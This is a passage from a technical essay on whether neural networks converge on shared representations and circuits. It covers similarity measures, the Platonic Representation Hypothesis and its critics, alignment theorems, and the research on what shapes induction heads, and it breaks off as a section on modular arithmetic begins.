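*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) extended this reasoning to networks trained on different tasks and even different kinds of data, proposing that they are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and texts are like the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

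They gave three reasons to expect this:

| Pressure | Why networks should converge | Type of explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks | Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few | Task demand |
| More capacity | Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation | A design with fewer limits |
| Simplicity bias | Training favours simple solutions, especially in larger networks | Optimization pressure |

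Greater capacity leads to convergence only if there is a single best representation. A larger network also has more ways of doing the same thing, which is why the contravariance principle compares networks of a fixed size. Huh and colleagues argue that simplicity bias would keep a network with a billion parameters from learning an overly complicated way to represent a dog. Much of the argument for convergence in large networks therefore depends on optimization pressure.

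*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a method for training recurrent networks that penalizes activity that can be linearly predicted from earlier solutions. The resulting networks solved the same tasks by holding information in constantly changing patterns of activity rather than a stable one, and some did better than ordinary networks in unfamiliar conditions. The tasks evidently allowed several solutions, but ordinary training kept finding the same type, apparently because of its bias toward simplicity.

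Optimization pressure may lead networks to a common solution under one training setup but not another. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) compared networks with small and large output weights, which determine how strongly internal activity affects the output. On one task, three networks with small output weights had nearly the same internal dynamics, apart from a rotation, while three with large output weights solved it with visibly different dynamics.

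### How researchers measure similarity

Two networks may have different numbers of neurons in a different order, so researchers cannot simply compare their activations one by one. Instead they show both networks the same inputs, or matching images and captions, and compare how each network arranges them. The usual measures differ in what they ignore:

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores |
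|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | How well a linear map predicts one network's activations from the other's | Rotation and stretching |
| CKA (centred kernel alignment) | The main directions along which the inputs vary | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| RSA (representational similarity analysis) | The ranking of distances between all pairs of inputs | Rotation and uniform scaling |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which inputs are closest to each input | Exact distances |

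Huh and colleagues mainly used mutual nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, let $N_k^A(i)$ be the $k$ inputs that network A places closest to it, and $N_k^B(i)$ the same for network B. The score is the average overlap:

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

If a photograph's ten nearest neighbours and its caption's ten nearest neighbours have two items in common, that pair contributes 0.2.

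Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of test tasks arranged images more similarly to one another. They also compared vision models with language models, using images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images. But the highest alignment scores were only about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and they left open whether this meant poor alignment or strong alignment with some noise.

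They also gave a mathematical argument for an idealized world. Suppose that a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. Under certain assumptions, it will learn vectors $f(x)$ with

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b)=\log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)}+c$$

where $P(x_a,x_b)$ is the probability that $x_a$ and $x_b$ occur together and $c$ is a constant. If every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one caption, images occur together exactly as often as their captions do. A network trained on images and one trained on captions will then have the same dot products, up to a constant.

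Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions leave out most of what an image contains. Even in the idealized world, the result determines only the dot products between vectors, which stay the same if we rotate all the vectors together. Such a rotation can spread what one neuron encodes across hundreds of neurons, and none of the four measures in the table can detect it.

### Correcting for chance and model size

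A larger model can score higher simply because it is larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two ways this happens, one involving a model's width (the number of activations in a layer) and the other its depth.

The effect of width is easy to see in the formula for linear CKA. Let $X$ and $Y$ contain two networks' activations for $n$ inputs, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. Then

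$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated, each entry of $X^{\top}Y$ is small but rarely exactly zero, and wider networks have more entries to add up. For pure noise with equal variance in all $d$ columns of each matrix, chance alone gives a score of roughly

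$$\text{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{d/n}{1+d/n}$$

In the comparisons that Gröger and colleagues repeated, $d/n$ ranged from 0.19 to 8. Unrelated noise would score about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so their scores are usually inflated less. Mutual nearest neighbours has a chance score of $k/(n-1)$, which is about 0.01 for 10 neighbours among 1,024 inputs, however wide the networks are.

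Depth matters because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and then repeating the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they took the score $\tau$ that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded as their new zero:

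$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 becomes 0.14 if $\tau$ is 0.30.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, so their results weaken the evidence for global convergence but don't rule it out.

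### Coarse and fine agreement

A collection of 1,024 pictures is sparse. If it includes only a dozen dogs, the ten nearest neighbours of a terrier may be almost all the other dogs, and two networks will agree on them merely because both recognize dogs. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, therefore compared a vision model and a language model on much larger collections:

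| Neighbours compared | Score with 1,024 pairs | Score with 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

The scores on 15 million pairs are still far above chance, but identical representations would agree at every scale. When Koepke and colleagues kept the neighbourhood at 1% of all items as the collection grew, agreement remained stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they argue that the "local" agreement of Gröger and colleagues is agreement about broad categories.

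They also tested whether alignment with vision models continued to rise with capability in newer language models. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, newer models scored higher than older ones but did not align more closely with vision models. The trend partly continued on two measures closer to ordinary text prediction. Longer captions improved alignment only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

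These results are strong evidence against a single representation shared by vision and language, but much weaker evidence against similarity among language models. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the large collections. Six language models from different families also ranked the distances between captions of similar images in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Some of this agreement may come from overlapping training text, so the models can't be counted as independent cases.

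Two theoretical papers suggest how such agreement could arise. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) models each network's representation of an object as a combination of the object's attributes, noise, and directions and magnitudes specific to that network. Two networks can then place the same objects near each other even though their overall geometry differs. In this account, stronger models agree more because they have less noise. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) derives the alignment between two simplified, linear networks trained on separate samples of the same kind of data. The alignment depends on how much data there is and how noisy it is. A shared source of data can therefore produce similar representations even when the training sets have no examples in common.

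Philosophers have objected to the hypothesis on other grounds. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but finds the Platonic interpretation unclear. It argues that representations cannot converge to reality as Huh and colleagues define it, because they define it as a sequence of events, which is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that correlations cannot establish what a representation is about. If a neuron responds to dogs and to distant foxes, it may represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it may represent "dog or distant fox" and always be right. Two networks with such neurons could have the same similarity scores in either case. This objection affects claims about what a shared circuit detects more than claims that the circuit exists.

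### From similar representations to matching units

Yamins and Nayebi have tried to prove contravariance mathematically, and their result bears more directly on circuits than any of the similarity scores do. They call two networks *weakly aligned* at a layer if a linear map (plus a constant) converts one network's activations into the other's. The networks are *strongly aligned* if individual units match, apart from their order and scale. They prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, then the units that the task requires in the earlier layer are strongly aligned.

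The proof depends on the nonlinear step between layers. In many networks this is the ReLU function, $\max(z,0)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Suppose that network A has two units with inputs $z_1$ and $z_2$, and that network B's units instead receive

$$u_1=z_1+z_2,\qquad u_2=z_1-z_2$$

A linear map converts one pair into the other, so the networks are weakly aligned at this point. After the ReLU, A's outputs bend where $z_1=0$ and where $z_2=0$, while B's bend where $z_1=-z_2$ and where $z_1=z_2$. A linear map can stretch or combine these outputs but cannot move the bends to different inputs. If both networks use these units, they will therefore no longer be weakly aligned at the next layer. It follows that two networks that use their units and are still weakly aligned at the next layer must have matching units.

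The number of matches depends on the task. Let $d$ be the number of units in A's layer and $m$ the smallest number of nonlinear units with which a network of this design can solve the task to the required accuracy. Then

$$\text{share of A's units with a match in B}\;\ge\;\frac{m}{d}$$

If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 600, the theorem guarantees that at least 60% match, but if the task requires only 50, the guarantee falls to 5%. A task is "hard" in this sense if it requires most of a layer's units, so the same task can be hard for a narrow network and easy for a wide one. It is therefore difficult to infer from the theorem that larger networks converge, unless the task also grows.

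A further theorem assumes weak alignment only at the last layer, rather than at every layer. Alignment then spreads backwards through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering". The networks must be *minimal*, which roughly means that no unit duplicates what others in the same layer do. The result can also fail for certain exceptional combinations of weights. Weights chosen at random would almost never form such a combination, but trained weights are not random. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, though they leave the question open.

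Real networks never agree perfectly at the last layer, and small disagreements there may allow large ones in earlier layers. In the version of the theorem that permits errors, the guaranteed share of matching units falls as the squared error grows, and each layer multiplies the squared error by a constant $L^2$. If $L$ were 2, ten layers would multiply the squared error by about a million. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for standard architectures.

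In transformers, matching provably extends to MLP neurons and attention heads, but not to the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Two heads can match even if their queries and keys differ, because rotating a head's queries and keys together leaves its attention scores unchanged. If units match at every layer, the weights between them must usually match too, apart from scale. Minimal networks that met all the conditions would therefore share much of their wiring.

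Trained language models are probably not minimal. Yamins and Nayebi point out that larger models keep improving, which suggests that they use their extra units, but a unit can be useful without being necessary. For example, behaviours survived the pruning in *Circuit Condensation*, which suggests that the original models had some redundancy. Yamins and Nayebi also cite redundant and unused units as one reason why harder tasks made the weights of recurrent networks less alike. Networks with redundant units do not satisfy the conditions for zippering, so Yamins and Nayebi's claim that convergence is "probably inevitable" goes beyond what anyone has shown about real networks.

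### Similar representations, different circuits

Without minimality, two networks can represent their inputs similarly but compute those representations differently. Suppose two language models process the sequence A B C A B. One uses the usual induction circuit, in which a previous-token head has marked C as following B. The other uses the position-based algorithm that Elhage and colleagues mention. By the end, both have added the information "C comes next" to the residual stream at the last position. Their representations there could be nearly identical across thousands of texts, even though their circuits differ.

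Comparing the earlier layers as well might reveal the difference, because only one model needs the previous-token marks. But the marks may account for only a small part of the activity. In one comparison of vision and language models, Koepke and colleagues found that three directions carried 80% of the weight in CKA. A circuit that relied on other directions could differ completely between two models and barely change the score. Both models could also contain the marks, with only one using them for induction.

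Model stitching is a more direct test. Researchers connect the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained linear map and check whether the combination still works. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi did this with networks trained on ImageNet and Places365, and found early layers more interchangeable than later ones. Success shows that the later layers can use what the early ones provide, but not that both networks' early layers compute it in the same way. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks were compatible even though their internal representations were misaligned. *Representational Convergence is not One Thing*, an essay on this debate, mentions number representations that have the same frequencies but support different computations.

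For induction heads, the argument from difficulty also depends on which task we consider. Continuing a repeated sequence is easy enough for a network with two layers of attention heads, so contravariance gives little reason to expect only one mechanism for it. Predicting all the text on the internet is much harder, but that difficulty constrains the induction circuit only if the rest of the network depends on how the circuit works. Either algorithm would work if later layers use only the predicted token. But if several other circuits also use the previous-token marks, replacing the marks would disrupt those circuits too. Casein kinase 1's active site has probably stayed unchanged for a similar reason, because the enzyme has other functions.

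We can therefore expect large language models trained on a broad range of text to represent it in similar ways, and small models trained on narrow tasks to vary more. Whether a new model builds its induction heads from previous-token heads is a separate question that depends on its design, its data and the solutions training tends to reach.

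## What induction heads depend on

Continuing a repeated sequence is easy enough that several mechanisms could do it, yet researchers keep finding the same two-step circuit. A previous-token head marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer reads those marks. To find out why this circuit recurs, we can change the data, the architecture or the training separately, then check whether the network still copies from its context and whether it still uses this circuit.

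### How common the heads are

In 2022 Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers but not in those with one, and then in language models with up to 13 billion parameters. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) reports them in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b, which come from three developers. For *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), Godey and Artzi trained ordinary transformers with 1.7 billion parameters and counted 13 to 15 induction heads in each. They counted a head if, on repeated random sequences, it gave more than 30% of its attention to the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

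A head can pass such a test without helping the model much, so researchers also switch the heads off and measure the effect. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this experiment on a task in which models had to learn the pattern behind a synthetic sequence. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but still beat chance. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

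All of these models are transformers that learned mainly from human text. The next transformer trained on text will therefore probably have induction heads, but we can't tell from these models whether the text or the architecture is responsible.

### Copying tokens and copying words

The usual test also misses a second kind of head. Language models often split a word into several tokens, such as "w", "ax" and "wing" for "waxwing". An ordinary induction head copies one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues found what they call concept induction heads, which attend to the end of a whole word and copy its meaning.

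To find heads that carry whole words, the researchers gave a model random tokens followed by a word of several tokens, then repeated the random tokens and the word's first token. They took each head's output at the last repeated random token, just before the word began again, and inserted it into a run in which nothing repeated. They then measured the probability of the word's second token one position later, after the first token. If that probability rose, the head was probably carrying the whole word, since a token-level head would promote only the first token.

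They then switched off the highest-scoring heads of each kind in Llama-2-7b and tested the model on lists of words:

| Task | Without token heads | Without concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Unaffected |
| Translation, synonyms and antonyms | Unaffected | Much worse |
| Copying English words | Unaffected | Unaffected |

The model could still copy English words with one kind of head switched off, because either kind can do it. When Feucht and colleagues switched off 32 token heads and asked the model to copy a sentence, it produced a paraphrase. Llama-3-8b likewise wrote different but equivalent code when asked to copy a short Python loop. The separation between the two kinds of head was similar in OLMo-2-7b but less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

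Two models could therefore have similar token heads but different concept heads, and a test on random tokens would not reveal the difference, because random tokens don't form words. The two kinds of head may also be related. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads were good at copying single tokens earlier in training, although this pattern was less clear in Pythia.

### Changing the data

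Researchers suspected early on that copying from context depends on how the training data are distributed. In 2022 Chan and colleagues trained networks to label images after seeing a few labelled examples, which a network can do by using those examples or by remembering labels from training. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), the networks relied more on the examples when the data were bursty, meaning that similar items appeared in clusters, and when the images within a class varied or the classes changed their membership. Only a long-tailed distribution, with a few common classes and many rare ones, produced both abilities at once.

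Human language is bursty and long-tailed, so these results suggested a reason why language models develop induction heads. But the experiment used image labelling, which is a different task, and examined the network's behaviour rather than its circuits.

Aoyama and colleagues tested language models directly. Their main model was a two-layer GPT-2 with eight heads per layer and 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of English web text. They selected the text to vary the share of training segments that contained a repeated pair of adjacent tokens, and kept segment length and batch size fixed. Induction heads were stronger when more segments contained a repetition, and none formed when only 30% did.

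This is close to the ideal experiment on task demand, although the selected segments could still differ in other ways, for instance in subject matter. Aoyama and colleagues therefore also generated artificial text, in which each token followed the previous one about as often as in real English and they could set the amount of repetition themselves. They varied two quantities:

$$f=P(A,B,\dots,A),\qquad r=P(B\mid A,B,\dots,A)$$

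The frequency $f$ is how often a token recurs after an earlier appearance, and the reliability $r$ is how often the same successor then follows it. They trained 60 models with different combinations and fitted a curve to the results. An induction head's score reaches half its maximum at roughly

$$r=0.156\,f^{-0.378}$$

| Frequency of recurring tokens | Reliability needed |
|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
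| 10% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 90% | 16% |

If tokens seldom recur, the repetitions must be very reliable for a head to form. Reliability matters more than frequency ($r$ and $f$, respectively). Text with $f=0.1$ and $r=0.9$ contains as many repeated pairs as text with $f=0.9$ and $r=0.1$, but only the first produced induction heads. We should expect this if heads form because copying reduces errors, since a model that copied in the second kind of text would usually be wrong.

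However, induction heads did not always form when copying was useful. In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated tokens that did not depend on the token before them, except in added repetitions. Even with $f=0.9$ and $r=0.9$, which would have made copying very useful, no induction heads formed by their main measure. They suggest that a model may not learn to use earlier tokens if the current token doesn't help predict the next one. Other measures showed partial signs of induction in some of these models, so the failure may not be complete. Still, the result suggests that learning which tokens tend to follow each other is a step towards the induction circuit, and that without this step, training may not produce the circuit.

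Data and input format can also change what the circuit computes. Suppose A has occurred three times, followed twice by B and once by C. Strict counting gives B a probability of 2/3, C 1/3 and every other token zero, which is overconfident after three observations. One remedy is to add a small pseudocount to every token. With ten possible tokens and a pseudocount of 0.1, the probabilities become 0.525 for B, 0.275 for C and 0.025 for each of the others. Another remedy is to give some weight to places where the preceding text matches only partly.

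According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), a two-layer induction circuit can use both partial matches and pseudocounts. Models trained without a special marker at the start of each sequence relied on partial matches. Models trained with the marker used pseudocounts, and combined them with partial matches when the data made this worthwhile. Two models with the same circuit can therefore make different predictions from the same text.

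### DNA and proteins

Biological sequences are a stronger test of whether in-context learning requires human language. Breslow, Mishra and Revsine (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, studied Evo2, a model trained mainly to predict the next letter of DNA. They gave Evo2 and language models equivalent puzzles, written in DNA letters for Evo2, and both improved steadily as the number of examples in the context grew. Human language is therefore not necessary for in-context learning. But Evo2 combines attention with other kinds of layer, so its success does not imply that it has induction heads.

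Evidence about the heads themselves comes from *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026), which examined ESM-3 and ESM-C, two transformers trained to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Proteins often contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations in one copy. Both models filled in a hidden amino acid correctly about 99% of the time when the two copies were identical, and about 79% of the time when they differed.

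In ESM-3, 149 of the 1,152 attention heads consistently mattered for inexact repeats. Of these, 99 attended to positions at a fixed distance, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and 7 were induction heads. Early layers gathered information about each position's surroundings. The induction heads, in the middle layers, then attended to the corresponding position in the other copy and raised the probability of the amino acid there.

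This resembles the circuit in language models, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. ESM-3 cannot match the current token, because that is the one it has to fill in. It has to match the neighbours on either side instead and copy the amino acid that lines up with the gap. Heads that look a fixed distance away are still useful, but they need not look exactly one place back.

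Some other parts were specific to proteins. For example, certain neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution, which should help the model recognize a mutated copy. ESM-3 also used neurons related to protein folding. Pomerants and colleagues did not find such neurons in ESM-C, and they connect this difference to ESM-3's additional training on protein structure.

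Induction heads therefore do not require English or a training corpus shared with language models. But both protein models are transformers, so the experiment does not show how much the transformer design contributes.

### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer transformer cannot form the usual circuit, but it might copy in some other way. Aoyama and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Sanford and colleagues that one-layer transformers can perform the induction task only if their hidden dimension is exponentially larger.

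We can see why by counting how much information a layer can carry. Suppose that the context consists of $k$ pairs of tokens, that exactly one pair begins with X, and that the last token is also X. The model has to output the second token of that pair. At the last position, a head computes

$$\text{output}=\frac{\sum_{j\in\text{first}}e^{s_j}v_j+\sum_{j\in\text{second}}e^{s_j}v_j}{\sum_{j\in\text{first}}e^{s_j}+\sum_{j\in\text{second}}e^{s_j}}$$

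where $s_j$ is the head's score for position $j$ and $v_j$ is the value there. "First" and "second" refer to the first and second tokens of the pairs.

In a one-layer model, the score and value of a second token depend only on that token, its position and the X at the end. They don't depend on which token came before it. The two sums over second tokens are therefore the same whichever pair begins with X. Yet the right answer could be any of the $k$ second tokens, so the sums must contain enough information to recover all of them. With $h$ heads, values of dimension $m$, $p$ bits per number and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, this requires

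$$h\,(m+1)\,p\;\ge\;k\log_2 V$$

For example, 8 heads with 64 dimensions each and 16 bits per number can carry 8,320 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits, so this layer must fail on some contexts with more than about 530 pairs. A two-layer model avoids this limit because its first layer can copy each pair's first token into the second token's position. The second layer can then find the right position and needs to carry only one token.

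This explains why transformers need two steps to copy reliably from long contexts, but not why they would use previous-token marks rather than explicit position information, since both methods can use two layers.

### Models without attention

State-space models, such as Mamba, are an alternative to transformers. They process a text one token at a time and store information about it in a hidden state of fixed size. A transformer keeps separate keys and values for every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text.

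After reading A B C, a transformer can keep every position available and search for the earlier B only when B occurs again. A state-space model has to store the fact that C followed B before it is clear whether that fact will be useful. Its state can hold only a limited number of such facts, so a long enough sequence of random tokens will exceed its capacity. It can still copy if there are few facts to store or if it learns which ones to keep. Mamba also mixes each position with a few earlier ones before updating the state, which could do part of what a previous-token head does without anything like attention.

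Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, compared the two designs on a task that contains nothing but matching and copying. The context consists of random vectors $e_1,\dots,e_T$. One position $t_0$ is chosen at random, and the model receives a query related to the vector there. It has to predict a transformed version of the next vector:

$$\text{query}=C\,e_{t_0}+\text{noise},\qquad \text{target}=W\,e_{t_0+1}+\text{noise}$$

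where $C$ and $W$ are fixed matrices. The model cannot memorize which vector follows which, because the vectors are new each time.

Transformers learned the task reliably, and those that solved it had both a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. This held for models in the style of GPT-2 and Llama 3, with 2 to 32 layers and contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. The heads appeared as errors fell sharply. Gonon and colleagues then froze the circuit and retrained only the model's input and output layers on images of handwritten characters. The model quickly learned the new task, so the circuit did not depend on the random vectors it was trained on.

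State-space models and other designs without attention did substantially worse with similar resources, though the size of the gap depends on the task. Gonon and colleagues point out that such models can reliably solve some older recall tests, and that researchers designed several of the models to do so.

Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, found that a small version of Mamba forced much of its information through a few parameters in layer 20. When they multiplied selected activations there by a constant, the model's success at finding a fact hidden in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. So Mamba's weak retrieval is partly due to how information moves through the network, not only to how much the state can hold.

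Mamba has no attention heads in the ordinary sense, so it cannot contain an induction head as defined for transformers. It could still contain a circuit that matches and copies in some other way. Mohan and colleagues mention studies that report circuits shared by Mamba and transformers. These circuits have to be defined by their steps rather than their components, so two networks can share one even if none of their parts correspond.

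### A built-in copying component

Godey and Artzi made a much smaller change than removing attention. They kept the transformer and added a component that copies directly from the context. They trained these copy-paste models and ordinary transformers on the same web text with the same settings, so the demand for copying was the same for both.

An ordinary language model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The copy-paste model also gives a weight $\alpha_t(\tau)$ to every earlier position $\tau$. The copying component adds up the weights of all positions that contain the same token $v$, and the model then combines the two predictions:

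$$p_{\text{copy}}(v)=\sum_{\tau:\,x_\tau=v}\alpha_t(\tau),\qquad p(v)=(1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v)+\lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

The network learns when to copy by adjusting $\lambda_t$. Nobody tells it which tokens to copy.

| Models with 1.7 billion parameters | Ordinary | Copy-paste |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, on sequences of 128 tokens | 13–15 | 4 |
| Copying a random sequence | Gets worse as the distance grows | Almost perfect with full attention |

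The ordinary model with full attention predicted the repeated half of 2,048-token sequences worse than random guessing would. The copy-paste models usually concentrated induction in one strong head. Godey and Artzi conclude that the new component took over work that ordinary models spread across many heads.

This experiment separates the function from the circuit better than the others do. Copying still helped predict the data, and copying improved, but most of the usual induction heads did not form. If the task had required those heads specifically, the new component should not have made so many of them unnecessary.

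The built-in component has to find the token *after* the match, so the rest of the network probably still has to record which token came before each position. The component therefore replaces the induction head more directly than the previous-token head, and Godey and Artzi counted only induction heads.

The copying component also changes how the rest of the network learns. In the small models measured, the ordinary output layer lost over 99% of the training signal, measured by gradient size, and the copying component let more of it through. Blocking the signal from the copying component to the rest of the network removed most of the overall improvement. Some of the change in the number of heads could therefore come from better training rather than from the component performing the heads' function.

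### How training reaches the circuit

Gradient descent has to build the circuit from parts that may be of little use on their own. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied this in a transformer simple enough to analyse mathematically. The transformer receives $N$ items, each followed by a label, then one of the items again, and must give that item's label.

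The model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the dimension of the items, so it has 280,000 weights if $D$ is 100. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can only change these weights along 19 directions, whatever the value of $D$. In their experiments, only three of the 19 were important at the end. Leaving out details, the final model computes

$$r_i=\sum_j \mathrm{softmax}_j(\alpha\,m_{ij})\,a_j,\qquad \hat y=\gamma\sum_i \mathrm{softmax}_i(\beta\,a_q\cdot r_i)\,b_i$$

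Here $a_j$ are the items, $b_i$ the labels and $a_q$ the repeated item, and $m_{ij}$ is large when label $i$ belongs to item $j$. The number $\alpha$ makes each label retrieve the item before it, as a previous-token head would. Then $\beta$ compares the repeated item with the retrieved ones, and $\gamma$ outputs the label whose item matches. When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 numbers at zero, the circuit formed in nearly the same way, but slightly faster.

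They also proved that the three numbers always emerge in the same order, and the formula suggests why. All three start at zero, and so does the model's output. Increasing $\gamma$ helps immediately, because the average of all the labels contains a little of the right one. Changing $\beta$ has no effect until $\gamma$ is above zero, and changing $\alpha$ has no effect until $\beta$ is above zero. So in this model, retrieval of the previous item starts developing last, even though it comes first in the computation.

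These results depend on the strong assumptions that the weights start at exactly zero, the items and labels have no preferred directions, and the model keeps the outputs of its layers separate instead of adding them together. Real transformers start with random weights and learn from text full of regularities, so nothing confines them to 19 directions. The proof shows that training on a particular kind of data can lead to one circuit, but this is largely because that data is symmetric.

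Gonon and colleagues give another reason why training might produce this circuit rather than another. Their task allows many solutions, including some that do not retrieve anything. In a simplified attention model, they found that gradient descent kept increasing the weights in the direction that best separates the matching position from all the others, so attention concentrated increasingly on a single position. They proved this for training runs that reach almost zero error and meet several technical conditions.

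The previous-token step may develop suddenly or gradually, depending on the kind of attention. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) trained a single layer to copy the previous token. With the usual softmax, the error dropped abruptly once there were about 300 training examples. With linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the layer first attended equally to every position and then shifted gradually to the previous one. In this simple case, both versions ended up with the right pattern.

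#### Does a longer context help or hinder?

In Muşat and colleagues' model, the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length makes training take about four times as long. Aoyama and colleagues found the opposite in language models. If $B$ is the number of sequences in each batch and $C$ is their length, induction heads began to form after about

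$$U=\frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

updates. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the length reduces the number of updates by about 35%, although each update then involves twice as many tokens.

The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A longer context contains more positions to search, which makes the match harder to find. In natural text, it also provides more repetitions and more tokens to learn from in each update. Muşat and colleagues use a task with one question per sequence and assume perfect information about the data at every update, so a longer context can only make the task harder. Aoyama and colleagues believe that in ordinary language modelling, the two benefits outweigh the harder search. When they shortened the context to 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads formed.

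The same formula worked for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and including model size in the formula did not improve it. Changing the random seed also made little difference to the timing, although only three seeds were tested. This is further evidence that the data and training setup matter more than the peculiarities of one network.

### Explaining the copying and explaining the circuit

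| What changed | Effect on copying | Effect on the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer repetitions in the training text | Less reason to copy | Weaker induction heads, then none |
| Protein sequences instead of text | About 99% accuracy on exact repeats | Induction heads form, but match neighbours instead of the current token |
| One layer instead of two | Fails on long contexts unless the layer is very large | The usual circuit cannot form |
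| State-space layers instead of attention | Worse on some tasks, reliable on others | No attention heads to form it |
| A built-in copying component | Better | 4 induction heads instead of 13–15 |
| Linear attention instead of softmax | The previous-token step still works | That step develops more gradually |
| Model size or random seed | Not tested separately | Little effect on when the heads emerge |

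Task demand best explains the copying. Networks learn to copy when repetitions are frequent and reliable enough, whether the data are English or proteins, and several designs can do it. The main exception is the artificial text in which neighbouring tokens were otherwise unrelated, where strong demand did not produce clear induction heads.

Shared design explains more of the two-step circuit than shared data does. Attention makes it easy to compare tokens, and the circuit needs a second layer because a single layer is too limited. Replacing attention rules out the circuit in its usual form, and a small addition to the output makes most induction heads unnecessary even though the data have not changed. None of these networks inherited the circuit from another trained network, so the closest biological comparison is parallelism, as in the sticklebacks.

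Optimization pressure probably explains part of what remains. A two-layer transformer could in principle use positions instead of previous-token marks, but in Gonon and colleagues' experiments every transformer that solved the task had high scores for both of the usual heads. Their task may favour that solution, and most surveys of large language models test only the copying behaviour, so it is still unknown how often large models use the position-based algorithm.

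## Arithmetic in networks and the levels at which solutions agree

Two networks that both continue repeated sequences may do so with different circuits, so whether they have "the same solution" depends on how closely we compare them. Arithmetic is good for studying this because researchers know every right answer, can train hundreds of small networks on one problem, and can write the possible methods as formulas.

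### Addition on a clock

Most of this work concerns modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock: five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again at 12. In symbols, $9+5\equiv 2 \pmod{12}$, where 12 is the modulus. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The transformer soon memorized the training pairs, but it needed about 10,000 passes through them before it could answer new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking.

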